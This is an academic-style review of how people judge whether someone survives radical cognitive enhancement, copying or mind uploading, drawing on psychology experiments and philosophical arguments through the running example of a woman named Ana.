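The paper's subtitle refers to "radical cognitive enhancement", but its standard is going beyond what is *normal*, which is lower than Agar's standard of going far beyond what is currently *possible* for human beings. Someone whose memory improved from average to outstanding would meet the first standard but not the second. Larger gains would not necessarily make the user seem more robotic. At some point people might start to think of her as a sage or a god, and gods in most stories have feelings.

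Together with the work on drugs, these results put Ana in an awkward position. People find gains in ability the easiest to accept for themselves, because such gains seem to leave the self unchanged. But the same gains can make other people think the user has lost something human.

### Workers with smart glasses

The most recent experiments are in *Served by a cyborg* (Hess, Mende and colleagues, 2025), which reports three studies of how customers respond to "frontline cyborgs", employees who wear technology that takes their abilities beyond natural limits. A 2024 working paper by Hess and colleagues gives exoskeletons and smart glasses as examples. *Frontline Cyborgs at Your Service* (Grewal, Kroschke and colleagues, 2020), an earlier theoretical paper, predicted that such technology could make employees seem warmer and more competent but also less human.

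In the first two studies, customers responded differently to enhanced employees than to ordinary human service or to service that used technology in other ways. The researchers explain customers' satisfaction and loyalty by how warm, how competent, how much less than human and how much more than human the employee seems. They call the last perception superhumanization, and it is a useful addition because someone can seem both superhuman and cold.

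The third study found that how much the customer's outcome depends on the employee also matters. The working paper contrasts healthcare, where a lot depends on the employee, with retail, where little does. According to the Marketing Science Institute's summary, *How Will Consumers Respond to Cyborg Service?*, patients in settings such as healthcare may see an enhanced employee as less human, less warm and also less competent, and be less satisfied as a result.

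The drop in perceived competence is surprising. If people thought of ability and warmth as a trade-off, an enhanced nurse should seem colder but more capable. Perhaps patients credit the glasses and assume the nurse needs them. If so, the result may not extend to Ana, whose new ability would be her own. It could also be that once patients dislike a nurse, they rate that nurse lower on everything.

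Dependence on the enhanced person could matter a great deal in a family, though. A shopper who finds the assistant a bit mechanical can go elsewhere, but Ana's sister relies on Ana for affection and may notice or imagine a loss of warmth sooner than a stranger would.

The enhancements in these experiments are far from radical. An exoskeleton comes off at the end of a shift, and smart glasses don't alter the brain. More importantly, customers can judge whether the employee seems warm, but they can't tell whether she is still the same person because they have never met her before.

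### From ability to identity

The experiments suggest how a purely cognitive upgrade could make someone seem like a different person. For example, Ana's sister might learn that Ana can now reason far better than any human. Without any evidence that Ana has become colder, she might infer that Ana feels less than she used to, take this to mean that Ana cares less about other people, and conclude that this isn't really Ana.

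The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. Castelo and colleagues' first study supports the step from ability to missing emotion, at least for gains beyond normal levels. The last step, from a loss of concern to "not the same person", is the moral self effect, which is well supported. The step between them, from missing emotion to a loss of concern, has had less attention, and someone can feel less without caring less. A surgeon can seem mechanically calm and still sit up all night with a patient, and a robot could be scrupulously honest. If the sister only thinks that Ana has become harder to excite, she has little reason to think Ana's character has changed, but she has much more reason if she thinks Ana can no longer feel sorry for anyone.

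No study seems to have tested the whole chain, and evidence for some of the links isn't enough to assume that it holds. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three links has a strength of 0.5, where 1 is a perfect relationship. In the simplest statistical model, each step works only through the one before it, so the strengths multiply. The overall effect of ability on identity judgments would then be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.125, which a small experiment could easily miss even though each link is sizable.

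The chain also ends at the phrase "not the same person", which is ambiguous. Wilson observes in *Enhancement and Identity* that some scholars claim people are unlikely to survive enhancement, that others claim enhancement is dehumanizing, and that both claims assume a break between the person before and the person after. But these are different kinds of break. Calling someone robotic describes what she is like, or perhaps what kind of thing she is, but leaves open which individual she is. For example, a bank could regard Ana as a machine in human form and still hold her responsible for her loan.

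Dehumanization could harm Ana even if everyone agreed that she had survived. If her family believed that she no longer had feelings, they might stop comforting her or asking how she was. She could then grow distant because of how they treated her, and they would take the distance as proof that they were right.

### What patients with brain implants report

Nobody has had Ana's upgrade, but many people have implants that alter how their brains work. In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant a battery-operated device that delivers electrical pulses to a particular region of the brain. Its most common use is for Parkinson's disease, and at least 200,000 people worldwide have neural implants for this and related conditions. This is treatment rather than enhancement, but the patients can say what has changed, and they have families who knew them before.

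Earp and colleagues describe a 2006 study of 29 patients who had surgery for Parkinson's. Most reported better movement, easier daily activities and a better quality of life afterward. But 17 of the 24 married couples reported marital conflict, more than half of the patients could not return to work, and two thirds felt estranged from themselves. One said, "I haven't found myself again after the operation."

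In another study, patients had the treatment for obsessive compulsive disorder or for depression that hadn't responded to other treatments. They described feeling like themselves without the depression, or "back to" themselves. One possible reason for the difference is that people with depression may think the illness had hidden who they really are. A man with a tremor has probably never thought this about his tremor, so he doesn't have that explanation when he feels different after the operation.

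Both groups of patients were trying to regain something they had lost. Castelo and colleagues' results suggest that observers wouldn't see such people as robotic. Yet many of the Parkinson's patients felt strange to themselves, so restoring a patient's ability doesn't guarantee that they will feel like themselves.

Other researchers doubt that stimulation changes identity at all. Earp and colleagues refer readers to "Deflating the 'DBS Causes Personality Changes' Bubble", a 2018 critique by Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen. Even taken at face value, the reports don't isolate the effect of stimulation. Parkinson's disease keeps progressing after surgery. A marriage also changes when a patient who needed his wife's help every morning can suddenly dress himself, and the couple may quarrel about that without either of them having changed character. The group of 29 patients is also a small basis for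 any general claim.

Patients' words are no easier to interpret than the ratings in vignette studies. *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*, a magazine report reproduced on downes.ca, describes a trial patient called Leggett, whose implant gave her more control over her condition. It made her feel like "an entirely new person", and she was glad, because she had never before had a self she could trust. But her comparison with the past only makes sense if she is the same person who lacked that self.

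Earp and colleagues propose assessing patients' moral traits before and after stimulation to find out what leads patients or their families to say the patient is no longer the same person. Unlike the dementia survey, this wouldn't rely on relatives' recollections. If researchers also measured memory and reasoning at both times, they could see whether a gain in ability ever predicts a sense of estrangement when the patient's character hasn't changed.

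### The missing experiment

No published experiment, including those from 2025 and 2026, seems to have asked people directly whether a radically enhanced person is still the same individual. Döbler (2025) comes close in *Adapting ourselves from dawn till dusk*, which considers whether enhancement could disrupt our identity as *humans*, focusing particularly on dehumanization and on how people absorb others' judgments into their view of themselves. But someone could stop counting as human and still be the same individual, like the prince in a fairy tale who becomes a frog.

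In *Cognitive enhancement as transformative experience*, Tubig and Klein ask whether cognitive enhancement by brain stimulation is a transformative experience, which in philosophy usually means one that a person can't fully imagine beforehand and that may change what she values. Their question arose from interviews and similar research with people at risk of dementia. If enhancement is transformative, survey participants who predict whether they would still feel like themselves after an upgrade are guessing about something they can't fully imagine. An experiment should therefore ask some participants about themselves and others about someone else, whom they can at least judge from the outside.

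Such an experiment could use Ana's story. Everyone would read about her before and after her visit to the clinic, but the results would differ between groups. Her reasoning might stay the same, return to normal after an injury, reach the level of the best human reasoners, or go far beyond that of any human who has ever lived. Groups would also differ in what they learn about her feelings for other people: nothing, that they are as strong as before, or that they are gone. Combining the four results for reasoning with the three options for feelings would give twelve versions.

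Participants would rate how warm Ana seems and how much she has changed. They would then answer questions that test more directly whether they think she survived, such as how many people the story describes and whether the woman who wakes up still owes Ana's sister an apology. An extra version, in which Ana receives someone else's whole brain, would check that participants are willing to count two people when they think there are two. The study could also ask participants what else they imagined had changed.

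By a common rule of thumb, comparing two groups takes about 16/*d*² people in each for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size *d*. To detect a difference as large as the one between the two versions of Phineas, which was 0.36, the experiment would need about 125 people per group, or 1,500 for the twelve versions. To detect one half as large, it would need about 500 per group. At least the 1,500-person experiment is clearly feasible, since Earp and colleagues recruited more people than that for their studies of addiction.

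To test the chain, researchers would need to vary Ana's warmth instead of only measuring how warm she seems. Suppose bigger gains make her seem less like the same person when readers know nothing about her feelings, but make no difference when they know she loves her sister as much as ever. Then ability matters because readers infer coldness from it, and the clinic could help Ana a lot by letting her family spend time with her. If bigger gains still make a difference, there is another cause, possibly that the upgrade falls so far outside the normal course of a life. Researchers could check this by setting the story in a society where everyone gets the same upgrade at forty.

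Enhancement may not change how many people participants count. That number barely changed when Phineas turned cruel or when Jim lost his conscience. If participants clearly favored counting two people only after the most extreme gain in reasoning, even when Ana was as affectionate as before, that would be the first good evidence that people think a large enough gain in intelligence can replace someone with a different person.

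## How people judge uploads and copies

All three of Ana's upgrades leave her with the same living brain in the same body. If the clinic uploaded her instead, her mind would run on a computer, and her sister could no longer recognise her by her face and voice. Unlike enhancement, uploading could also leave two people who remember Ana's childhood, if the clinic could copy her mind without damaging her brain. Some philosophers call such people her *continuers*, meaning later people with some claim to be her.

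Psychologists have studied how people judge cases where someone gets a new body or where more than one candidate could be the original person, but they have mostly used stories about brain transplants and teleporters. When the stories involved computers, researchers usually asked whether uploading is right, not whether the person survives it.

### Jim's brain in a new body

As Everett and colleagues describe it, Blok, Newman and Rips (2005) gave participants a story in which doctors remove a man named Jim's brain, destroy his body and put the brain into a new one. Jim's memories survive the operation in one version but not in another. Participants tended to agree that the recipient was still Jim if he had Jim's memories, and to disagree if he didn't. Nichols and Bruno (2010) replicated the result in *Intuitions about personal identity*. They concluded that if theories of personal identity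 should rest on our intuitions, there is some support for the view that psychological characteristics are critical to a person's persistence.

The transplant results are encouraging for uploading in one respect, because people evidently accept that Jim can survive without the rest of his body. But Jim keeps his brain. An upload would have Ana's memories without any of her brain, so these results don't show whether people would consider memories enough.

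These results don't contradict the moral self effect. In Blok and colleagues' experiment, losing his memories was enough to make people deny that the patient was Jim, whereas the average participant in Strohminger and Nichols's study still counted an amnesiac as Jim. But Blok and colleagues varied only memory, so their experiment can't show whether losing memories matters more than losing one's conscience. Strohminger and Nichols also found that memory matters somewhat.

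The two Jims also differ in what else they have lost. Strohminger and Nichols's patient keeps his body and much of his brain, and participants are told explicitly that he thinks and acts as before apart from his amnesia. The earlier Jim has already lost his body, so once his memories go too, there is little left to recognise him by. Some participants may also have assumed that a brain without memories had lost its character. If this is right, memory could matter more for an upload, which has no familiar body, than for any of Ana's upgrades.

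The Lithuanian results, which suggest that people don't treat memory as necessary for being the same individual, come from *Folk concepts of person and identity*, a reply to Nichols and Bruno by Berniūnas and Dranseika (2016). They also argue that people have separate concepts of a person and an individual, and can think an individual has lasted through a transformation but is no longer a person. Ana's sister might likewise believe that the uploaded program really is Ana, but that Ana is no longer a person.

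Whether people think someone has survived may depend heavily on how the story is told. The philosopher Bernard Williams predicted that people would think a person goes where their memories go if a story described two people swapping bodies, but stays with their body if it described someone tampering with a mind, even though the outcome was the same. *Putting your money where your self is* (Woike, Collard and Hood, 2020) reports that experiments have confirmed this. A clinic could describe the same procedure as moving Ana into a computer, or as destroying her brain and starting a program that has her memories.

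### One person in two places

In 1560, a French court had Arnaud du Tilh hanged for stealing the identity of Martin Guerre. Du Tilh had lived with Guerre's wife and children for three years. According to Woike and colleagues, the real Guerre's return from the war was enough evidence for the court, since two men could not both be Martin Guerre. If the clinic copied Ana's mind and left her brain intact, she and the copy would both claim to be Ana, but neither would be lying.

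Many people accept that two copies can both be the original person, although logic seems to rule this out, just as Parfit couldn't be identical with both of the people who each got half of his brain. Weaver and Turri (2018) told participants about Derek, whom a teleporter copies and sends to two planets at the same moment. One copy hugs his mother on Mars and the other hugs his wife on Venus. According to De Freitas and Rips, 70% of participants said that Derek had hugged both women, rather than only his wife, only his mother, or neither. The story gives no reason to choose one copy over the other, so the only other answer that treated them equally was "neither", which suggests that Derek no longer existed. Most people apparently found that harder to believe than one man being in two places. Like Parfit, they may have been reluctant to count two successes as a failure to survive.

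People also judge objects this way. In another experiment that De Freitas and Rips cite, as many as half of the participants said that both pieces of a split iceberg were the original iceberg.

De Freitas and Rips suspected that people say "both" mainly when they have no reason to choose. They asked 350 people to imagine that scientists had made a perfect copy of their body and brain, and to say whether the original, the copy, neither or both "is you" at the end. When the original was still alive and the story described the copy only from the outside, 87% chose the original, 13% chose both and nobody chose the copy alone. If people judge copies on computers the same way, nearly everyone would say that the woman in the recovery room was Ana, whether or not they thought the program was Ana too.

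In other versions, the scientists kill the original just before the copy wakes up. De Freitas and Rips then varied how participants learned about the copy. The first group below comes from their original experiment, and they recruited new participants for the other three.

| What participants read about the copy after the original's death | "The copy is me" | "Both are me" |
|---|---|---|
| Its physical and mental traits match the original's | 11% | 13% |
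| A request to imagine seeing the world through its eyes | 26% | 15% |
| It feels just like you, but in a different body | 22% | 27% |
| It also feels that it was in the original's body a moment ago | 29% | 32% |

In the first row, only 24% of participants said the copy was them in any sense, and about three quarters chose either the dead original or neither. This weakens the hope that a good enough copy will count as survival. The copy also has a living human brain and a human body, which a program on a computer would lack.

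By the last row, the total has risen to 61%. The copy is no better than before, but participants have now read a description of how being the copy feels, including the line "You feel like you are here, in the copy's body." That comes close to giving them the answer. De Freitas and Rips also point out that "both" may have meant "I was the original and now I am the copy", which is a consistent belief. Still, it is striking that a few sentences could change so many people's answers, and a company selling uploads would presumably use similar descriptions.

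In another experiment, 176 people first read that the original had died and later that the scientists had revived it. The share who identified with the copy alone fell from 32% to 16%. Of those who first chose the copy, 23% switched to the original, 34% stayed with the copy and 41% now said both. So some people reason as if a person survives only when there is no better candidate, but the largest group accepted both candidates.

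De Freitas and Rips also tested whether people would still say "both" after thinking about what that answer implies. In this version, Derek steps into a teleporter at home and comes out at both a friend's house and a relative's house, leaving his own house empty. One group was asked who Derek was at the end. A second group read that both men went back to Derek's house that evening, and was asked which of them could get into bed with his wife. In the first group, 62% answered "both", compared with 57% in the second.

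De Freitas and Rips conclude that people are less willing to count two Dereks once they understand the practical commitments. Their statistical test found a reliable effect, but such tests compare "both" with one particular alternative. The overall share of "both" answers fell by only 5 points, which could easily happen by chance in groups of about 135 people. The question is also an odd measure of identity, because a participant might reasonably think the decision was up to Derek's wife. More importantly, a majority gave both men a husband's privileges.

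The last experiment asked 208 people to imagine going through the split themselves and rate, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed that they would exist at both houses at once. The average was 71. It was 78 in a group that had first tried to imagine experiencing both houses together, but only 26% of that group said they had managed to imagine being two consciousnesses. The rest had pictured a split screen, flipped between the houses or superimposed one scene on the other. De Freitas and Rips take this as evidence that people don't really represent themselves as two individuals, despite their ratings.

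Failing to imagine seeing two houses at once is no sign that someone is insincere in saying both men are Derek, because each man sees only one house. The data also have a more basic weakness, because the researchers had to exclude 91 of their 299 recruits, who couldn't say whether the story was about plane travel, teleportation or farming.

### Who should get the money

A perfect copy has everything the original had, so these experiments can't show which parts of a person people think carry identity into a new body. Woike and colleagues separated these parts, drawing on the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory that a later person is you only if they are close enough to you and closer than anyone else. Nozick left open what closeness consists of and thought that people could weigh its components differently.

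In the story, an accident occurs while you are travelling through hyperspace, and two people will come out in your place. Five items are divided between them: your memory and knowledge, your personality and psychology, your body, your friends, and your possessions. For each item, one person has yours and the other has that of a random stranger of your age and sex. Across two studies, 1,525 Americans each read about one of the 32 possible ways to divide the items.

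The 704 people in the first study divided $100,000 in compensation between the two travellers before the accident happened. They gave more to a traveller who had their personality or their memories, and each raised the share by about the same amount. The other three items made no reliable difference. But the most common choice was a roughly even split, and some participants misunderstood the task and gave extra to whichever traveller had lost more.

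In the second study, 821 participants chose one traveller to receive an inheritance that nobody could divide or sell, so they could not share it fairly. Memory now clearly mattered most. Having the original's memories multiplied a traveller's odds of being chosen by about 9.5, compared with 3.7 for personality, 1.6 for the body and 1.5 for friends. Possessions still made no reliable difference. These figures come from a statistical model that can also estimate how often people would choose a traveller with a particular combination of these features.

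| What the traveller has of the original (the rival has everything else) | Estimated chance of inheriting |
|---|---|
| Body only | 13% |
| Personality and psychology only | 26% |
| Memory and knowledge only | 47% |
| Memory and personality | 76% |

By this estimate, someone with only Ana's memories would have a nearly even chance of being chosen over a rival with her personality, body, friends and possessions. Someone with her memories and personality, which is roughly what an upload is supposed to have, would usually win. This result favours uploading more than the first row of the copying experiment does. But both travellers are human beings, and participants had to choose one of them, so they could not leave the money to nobody on the ground that they would be dead.

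Memory again ranked first, which seems hard to reconcile with the moral self effect, and participants' direct ratings add to the difficulty. When they rated how important various attributes are for determining identity between persons, they put memories and personality at the top, followed by knowledge and psychology, with moral values below all four.

The difference probably comes from what replaces the traits a person loses. Strohminger and Nichols's Jim loses his conscience and gets nothing in its place. In the hyperspace story, someone who loses their psychology gets that of a random person, who is most likely about as decent as they were. The story also doesn't separate morality from the rest of personality, so the personality item may hide some of morality's importance. Finally, picking out one of two people is a different task. Only one traveller remembers your wedding, so that memory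 identifies you better than honesty, which many people share.

In Woike and colleagues' second study, agreement with "You have survived the incident" averaged 3.42, while agreement with "You are the same person as before the incident" averaged only 2.02 on the same scale. This fits the view that people interpret "the same person" as a question about similarity. Every participant had read that strangers' traits would replace some of their own, so they could sensibly deny being the same person while believing they had survived. Agreement that they were now two people averaged 2.19, though some participants agreed strongly.

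Giving money to a future person is only an indirect sign that someone considers that person to be themselves, since people also leave money to their children. The measure does have some support from real life, because Woike and colleagues cite research in which people who feel closer to their future selves save more.

### Approving of an uploaded scientist

Several Finnish-led studies have asked people about uploading a mind to a computer. *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) reported the first four, with 952 participants. In the basic story, a scientist injects himself with tiny machines that replace his brain cells one by one and copy the working of each cell to a computer. When the machines finish, they shut down and his body falls limp to the floor. He then wakes up inside the computer. Participants judged whether he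 had acted rightly.

Interest in science fiction strongly predicted approval of mind uploading. People who were anxious about death also approved more, as one would expect if they saw uploading as a way to avoid it. People who cared about moral purity, or who were easily disgusted by sexual matters, were more likely to condemn the scientist who uploaded his mind. The researchers varied whether his body died and where his mind went (in some versions, an android, an artificial brain or a chimpanzee), but these details didn't account for the results.

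Two later papers share a single sample of 1,007 people. One of them, *The dark path to eternal life* (Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues, 2021), tested a worry among AI safety researchers that uploading might appeal most to callous people, who could then use superhuman abilities against everyone else. Approval of uploading was higher among people who scored higher on Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others for one's own ends, and among those more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. Psychopathy was not associated with approval, though the researchers had expected it to be.

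The other paper, *Would you exchange your soul for immortality*, compared people with different beliefs about death. On a scale from 1 to 7, approval averaged 4.58 among people who thought death is the end, 4.21 among those who were unsure and 3.91 among those who believed in an afterlife. The differences are reliable but modest, and all three averages are close to the midpoint of 4. People who felt that their lives mattered in the grand scheme of things also approved slightly less. The effect of religion may vary by country, since the 2018 research linked religiosity to lower approval in an American sample but not in a Finnish one.

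Moral approval of an upload isn't a judgment about whether the scientist survives it. A believer might condemn him for playing God while being sure that he is alive in the computer. An atheist might think he has killed himself and left a clever program behind, but still hold that it was his life to risk. Believers' moral judgments therefore don't show that they think the scientist dies because his soul doesn't go into the computer, though that view would fit with the finding that most people see a new individual when someone's soul has been replaced.

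The evidence on suicide is also mixed. The 2023 paper suggests that believers may disapprove of uploading because they see it as a kind of suicide. Yet in the 2018 research, people who condemned suicide were more accepting of uploading, which would be strange if they thought the scientist had killed himself. This weakly suggests that many participants thought he survived. Asking them whether he was still alive at the end would have provided much better evidence.

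Participants may also have thought he survived because the story uses "he" for both the person who injects himself and the one who wakes up inside the computer. The researchers also chose a procedure that leaves no second copy, so that participants wouldn't have to think about duplicates. These choices are reasonable for a study of morality, but they settle in advance the questions that matter most to Ana.

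None of these studies asked whether a person would survive being uploaded to a computer. De Freitas and Rips asked participants who they would be after duplication, and Woike and colleagues asked whether they would survive, but the survivor or copy has a human body in both sets of stories. The Finnish-led studies described a mind being put in a computer and asked participants whether that was morally right.

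### A visit to the afterlife

The study that comes closest to filling the gap is *Our Futures in Mind Uploading* (Thornton, Lang and colleagues, 2024). Its 128 participants spent an average of 71 minutes on a storytelling website called "Afterlives", where they watched clips about two fictional uploads and answered questions between clips. Nathan, from the television comedy *Upload*, lives as an avatar in a luxurious virtual world. Simon, from the video game *Soma*, wakes up almost ninety years after his brain is scanned. Fewer than a third of participants said they already knew a lot about the idea of uploading.

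Most participants wanted to go on existing only as an original, but 28% would also accept surviving as a copy. A majority were noticeably concerned that an upload would not truly be them. When Thornton and colleagues asked people to complete the sentence "If I was an upload, I would feel ...", most answers were negative. One person wrote, "Incomplete, I would not feel like myself." Others expected to feel curious or amazed.

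Only a minority of participants thought that life as an upload would be a direct continuation of their previous self. The most popular description was a new chapter in their life, which Thornton and colleagues call ambiguous. The phrase leans towards survival, since a new chapter belongs to the same book, but people also use it for a divorce or a new job, so participants may have meant only that a lot would change. Most thought the new existence would be worth living.

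The clips may well have influenced these answers. Shortly before the question about copies, participants watched Simon learn that he is a copy left behind while another version of him escapes into space, and heard him say that copies are "not us". No comparison group answered the questions without the clips. A gentler story might have produced more than 28%, much as a description from the inside made people more willing to identify with the copy in De Freitas and Rips's experiment.

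In a later study, 38% of participants said they would upload if their body was dying, compared with just over a quarter of the 82 people in a 2020 online survey. *Our futures in mind uploading* (Thornton, 2024), a doctoral thesis on the same research programme, describes this as part of a significant rise in favourable attitudes. But both samples are small, and the people in the later one had just spent over an hour with Nathan and Simon.

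Willingness to upload is also weak evidence that someone expects to survive. A dying person has little to lose and might upload for even a small chance of waking up. Some people might upload for their families, even if they didn't expect to survive.

When participants ranked the three most appealing features of uploading from a list of thirteen, being there for loved ones after death came first, with 165 points to 98 for greater happiness and well-being. Being "just a copy or clone" tied for third place among the worries, behind mental abuse and a loss of meaning. These answers are connected because an upload can comfort a family only if the family accepts it. Someone who thought an upload was merely a copy of her father might find its voice more painful than silence. But participants answered only as the person who would be uploaded, and nobody asked whether they would accept a parent or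 sister who came back that way.

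## Philosophical arguments for and against surviving enhancement

If survival is a fact that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, Ana's sister could accept an upload as Ana and be wrong. Most philosophers who write about enhancement assume survival is such a fact, and try to work out by argument which changes Ana would survive.

### Wishing a friend to become a god

Aristotle asks what we should wish for a friend. Being a god seems to be the best thing of all, but if she turned into one she would no longer be there to enjoy it, so a good friend would wish her something more modest. Walker (2008), in *Cognitive Enhancement and the Identity Objection*, applies this to *posthumans*, beings who might stand to us in intelligence as we stand to apes. The argument then runs:

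1. A person's right to enhance herself covers only changes that she survives.
2. Nobody could survive becoming posthuman.
3. So nobody can claim a right to become posthuman, or consent to it. She can consent only to dying and leaving her body as material for someone new.

Consent matters to Walker because he thinks scientists could already attempt radical enhancement. They could graft fetal neurons into a healthy adult's brain, or alter an embryo's genes so that it grows a larger brain. The experiment on an adult seems less troubling, since an adult can agree to the risks. But if the identity objection is right, it loses this advantage, because both experiments create a new person who didn't consent.

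The second premise is the doubtful one. Walker grants that some changes are fatal. Even without a theory of identity, it is clear that you would not survive having your molecules rearranged into a large bacterium. But he doubts that becoming posthuman is like this. He imagines catching a flesh-eating disease while scientists from Mars replace his legs, then his stomach and heart, and finally every neuron, with devices that perform the same functions. He would no longer belong to *Homo sapiens*, yet everyone who knew him would take him for the same person. This is a good reply to the view that survival requires staying in the same species. It is less relevant to enhancement, because the devices only duplicate what they replace and never improve his mind.

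Walker also suggests that we find Aristotle's example persuasive partly because we imagine the friend changing instantly. If she grew wiser over decades, her survival might seem no stranger than that of a fertilised egg that grows into an adult. On this view, Ana would at worst have to be enhanced gradually to survive.

But a scientist could turn someone into a bacterium gradually too, so gradual change can't be sufficient for survival. Something else has to carry over from one stage to the next. In *The Future of the Mind*, the philosopher Susan Schneider imagines someone who adds a memory chip, years later a chip for the internet, and then more and more. She asks, "At what point will you even be you?", a question that Walker's gradualism leaves unanswered.

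He also questions whether a change has to be gradual for a person to survive it. He invents a species, *Homo lamarkian*, whose two-day-old babies turn overnight into adults with full command of their language and culture. It would be odd to tell these people that their babies all die. The example suggests that our suspicion of sudden change is partly habit, which fits Molouki and Bartels's finding that people compare a change with the path they expect a life to take. But unlike Ana, a two-day-old has almost no memories, plans or attachments to lose.

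Walker admits that he has only sketched a defence, but the sketch is enough to show that people who raise the objection need a reason for thinking that becoming posthuman is more like becoming a bacterium than like growing up. The obvious difference is that a posthuman would have a highly developed mind, while a bacterium has none.

### Dying without noticing

Schneider's own argument relies on uncertainty. She sets it out in *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (Nautilus, 2019), an excerpt from her book *Artificial You*. In outline:

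1. An enhancement benefits you only if you still exist afterwards.
2. You still exist only if you keep your essential properties, the ones you must have for as long as you exist at all.
3. Philosophers disagree about what these are, and on some leading theories a merger with AI would remove them.
4. So a person who enhances herself might end her life without knowing it.

As Schneider puts it in *Future Minds*, an enhancement of this kind "does not really enhance you".

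Whether Ana would survive enhancement depends on which theory of personal identity is right. If survival requires psychological continuity, she could in principle move to silicon as long as her overall psychological configuration stayed the same. If a person is the material of her body and brain, replacing Ana's neurons with chips would end her, however well the chips worked. If there is no self, there is no survival to preserve or lose, though someone might still want to enhance because she values having more intelligence in the universe. Schneider also warns that chips may be unable to support consciousness, in which case replacing the wrong part of the brain would leave something that behaved like Ana but felt nothing.

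The argument shows that there is a risk, but the size of the risk depends on how likely each theory is and on what the clinic does. Suppose Ana thinks there is a one in ten chance that a person is the material of her brain. She should then put her risk of death at about one in ten if the clinic replaces all her neurons with chips, but much lower if it grafts in new neurons and leaves the old ones alone.

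Schneider argues more firmly against *patternism*, the view that a person is a pattern of information processing. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who holds this view, compares himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream, which persists while the molecules constantly change. Schneider challenges the view with an example from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, in which Jake Sullivan, who could die at any moment, pays a company to copy his mind into an android. He expects to wake up in the new body, but instead he hears a doctor telling him that he can come out of the scanner, and realises that he is still in his old body and still going to die.

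The android and the man in the scanner have the same pattern, but they can't both be the one man who lay down, just as the two people who each got half of Parfit's brain can't both be Parfit. Having the same pattern is therefore not enough to be the same person. Schneider considers also requiring that a person trace a continuous path through space and time. Under that requirement, the man who climbs out of the scanner is Jake, and the android mistakenly believes it is.

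This works against the simple version of patternism. A patternist could add, as many continuity theorists do, that a person survives only if there is no second candidate, though that also has odd results. Schneider also says that her requirement would rule out uploading of any kind. That seems too strong, because if chips gradually replaced Jake's neurons inside his own skull, nothing would jump from one place to another.

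Ana's three upgrades don't raise the duplication problem, because each leaves only one woman in the recovery room. They might still be a problem under patternism. Schneider counts the circuits for general reasoning and attention as part of the pattern, and the plain upgrade would rebuild those circuits. On a strict reading of patternism, that upgrade would threaten Ana's survival more than copying threatens Jake's survival as an android, since the android's pattern matches the original perfectly. But learning algebra also changes the pattern, so a sensible patternist has to allow some change and say how much.

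### Changing the story without ending it

DeGrazia (2005), in *Enhancement Technologies and Human Identity*, thinks that people who worry about enhancement have usually run two things together. One is numerical identity. The other is *narrative identity*, a person's conception of herself, including her central values, her implicit autobiography, and the people and roles she identifies with. A teenager who asks "Who am I?" is worried about the second and doesn't suspect that she has ceased to exist. DeGrazia finds the confusion in reasoning like this:

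1. This enhancement alters a person's identity.
2. Altering a person's identity is highly problematic.
3. So this enhancement is highly problematic.

The first premise is true of narrative identity. The second is a safe assumption only about numerical identity, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

DeGrazia thinks improving someone's mind would leave her numerically the same person on any serious theory of identity. The same organism would still be alive, and she would still remember her life before the procedure, keep most of her intentions and attitudes, and be able to reason and have experiences. Psychological theories require the same mental life to continue, but they don't require it to keep the same level of ability.

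Some traits might still be so central to a person's story that nobody should change them. DeGrazia considers seven candidates, including personality, intelligence, normal ageing and membership of *Homo sapiens*. On intelligence, he points out that parents send children to preschool and retired people do crosswords, and nobody complains that this violates who they are. Since genes and environment both shape the brain, he sees no reason why changing genes should violate the self when changing the environment is good parenting. In his view, a change that an adult freely chooses for a serious reason becomes part of the life she is making. He leaves open whether it is wrong to alter a central trait on a whim, such as having surgery to become less intelligent because it would be funny.

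DeGrazia's examples are much milder than Ana's upgrade. The most ambitious concerns Darian, an academic who wants genetic help to improve an average memory and to need a couple of hours less sleep. Darian's attitudes would probably survive those changes. Agar would deny that Ana's attitudes would survive a thousandfold gain, since he expects her to find her old life boring. Even if Agar is right, she would remember that life and be the same living organism, so DeGrazia's other reasons still apply. They also apply to the indifference upgrade, although it would destroy her narrative identity. DeGrazia could not appeal to memory if she had the memory-erasing upgrade, so her survival would then depend on a biological theory or on one that requires only continuing mental capacities.

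The biological theory supports Ana's survival only while she remains a living animal. *Why Christians Should Not Embrace Extreme Transhumanism* (2025) argues that inorganic enhancements could kill the animal, which is made of organic parts. The theory had made her survival look safest, but it would start to count against her survival as chips replaced more of her brain and body.

Consent is also less straightforward in a radical case. Darian can imagine sleeping less, but Ana may be unable to imagine what she would care about afterwards. Her agreement therefore shows that she chose the change, but not that she knew what she was choosing.

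### The transhumanist dilemma

*Transhumanists* hope to use technology to escape human limits such as ageing and death. In *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, Weir (2024) argues that they would face a problem even if uploading worked and the upload were conscious. He contrasts two views of identity. On the *intuitive view*, identity is all or nothing, and is a fact beyond anyone's physical and psychological characteristics, perhaps a fact about a soul. On the *revisionary view*, which Parfit defended, a person's survival consists of continuities in mind or body, as a nation's does. Whether England after 1066 was the same nation as before depends on how much continuity we require, and there may be no right answer.

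Weir's argument has four premises:

1. Transhumanists want to become posthuman so that they themselves can escape death and enjoy a better life.
2. That makes sense only if one's own future existence matters a great deal, and it matters that much only on the intuitive view.
3. Transhumanists think they can become posthuman because uploading would preserve their psychological pattern, which guarantees survival only on the revisionary view.
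4. The two views are incompatible.

He concludes that the standard case for transhumanism is incoherent.

The argument depends mainly on its second premise, which comes from Parfit. One reason to accept that premise is his divided-brain argument, with two computers in place of the two bodies. If an upload to one computer is as good as survival, switching on a second can't make it as bad as death, even though neither upload would then be you. The revisionary view also makes the border of survival partly arbitrary. If surgeons replaced half your brain with silicon, we would have to decide how much continuity is enough, and it is hard to see how anything important could depend on that decision.

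One response is to accept the revisionary view but insist that survival still matters. The philosopher Ernest Sosa imagines someone who loves cubes but is indifferent to solids with six square faces. When he learns that this is all a cube is, he should start valuing those solids rather than stop loving cubes. Weir replies with a person who values amethyst because she thinks it magically prevents drunkenness, and then learns that it is just violet quartz. She can reasonably lose interest. Which comparison fits depends on why people value survival. Someone who valued it because she believed in an indivisible soul is like the person who valued amethyst, but many people who have never believed in souls are afraid to die, and they seem more like the person who loves cubes.

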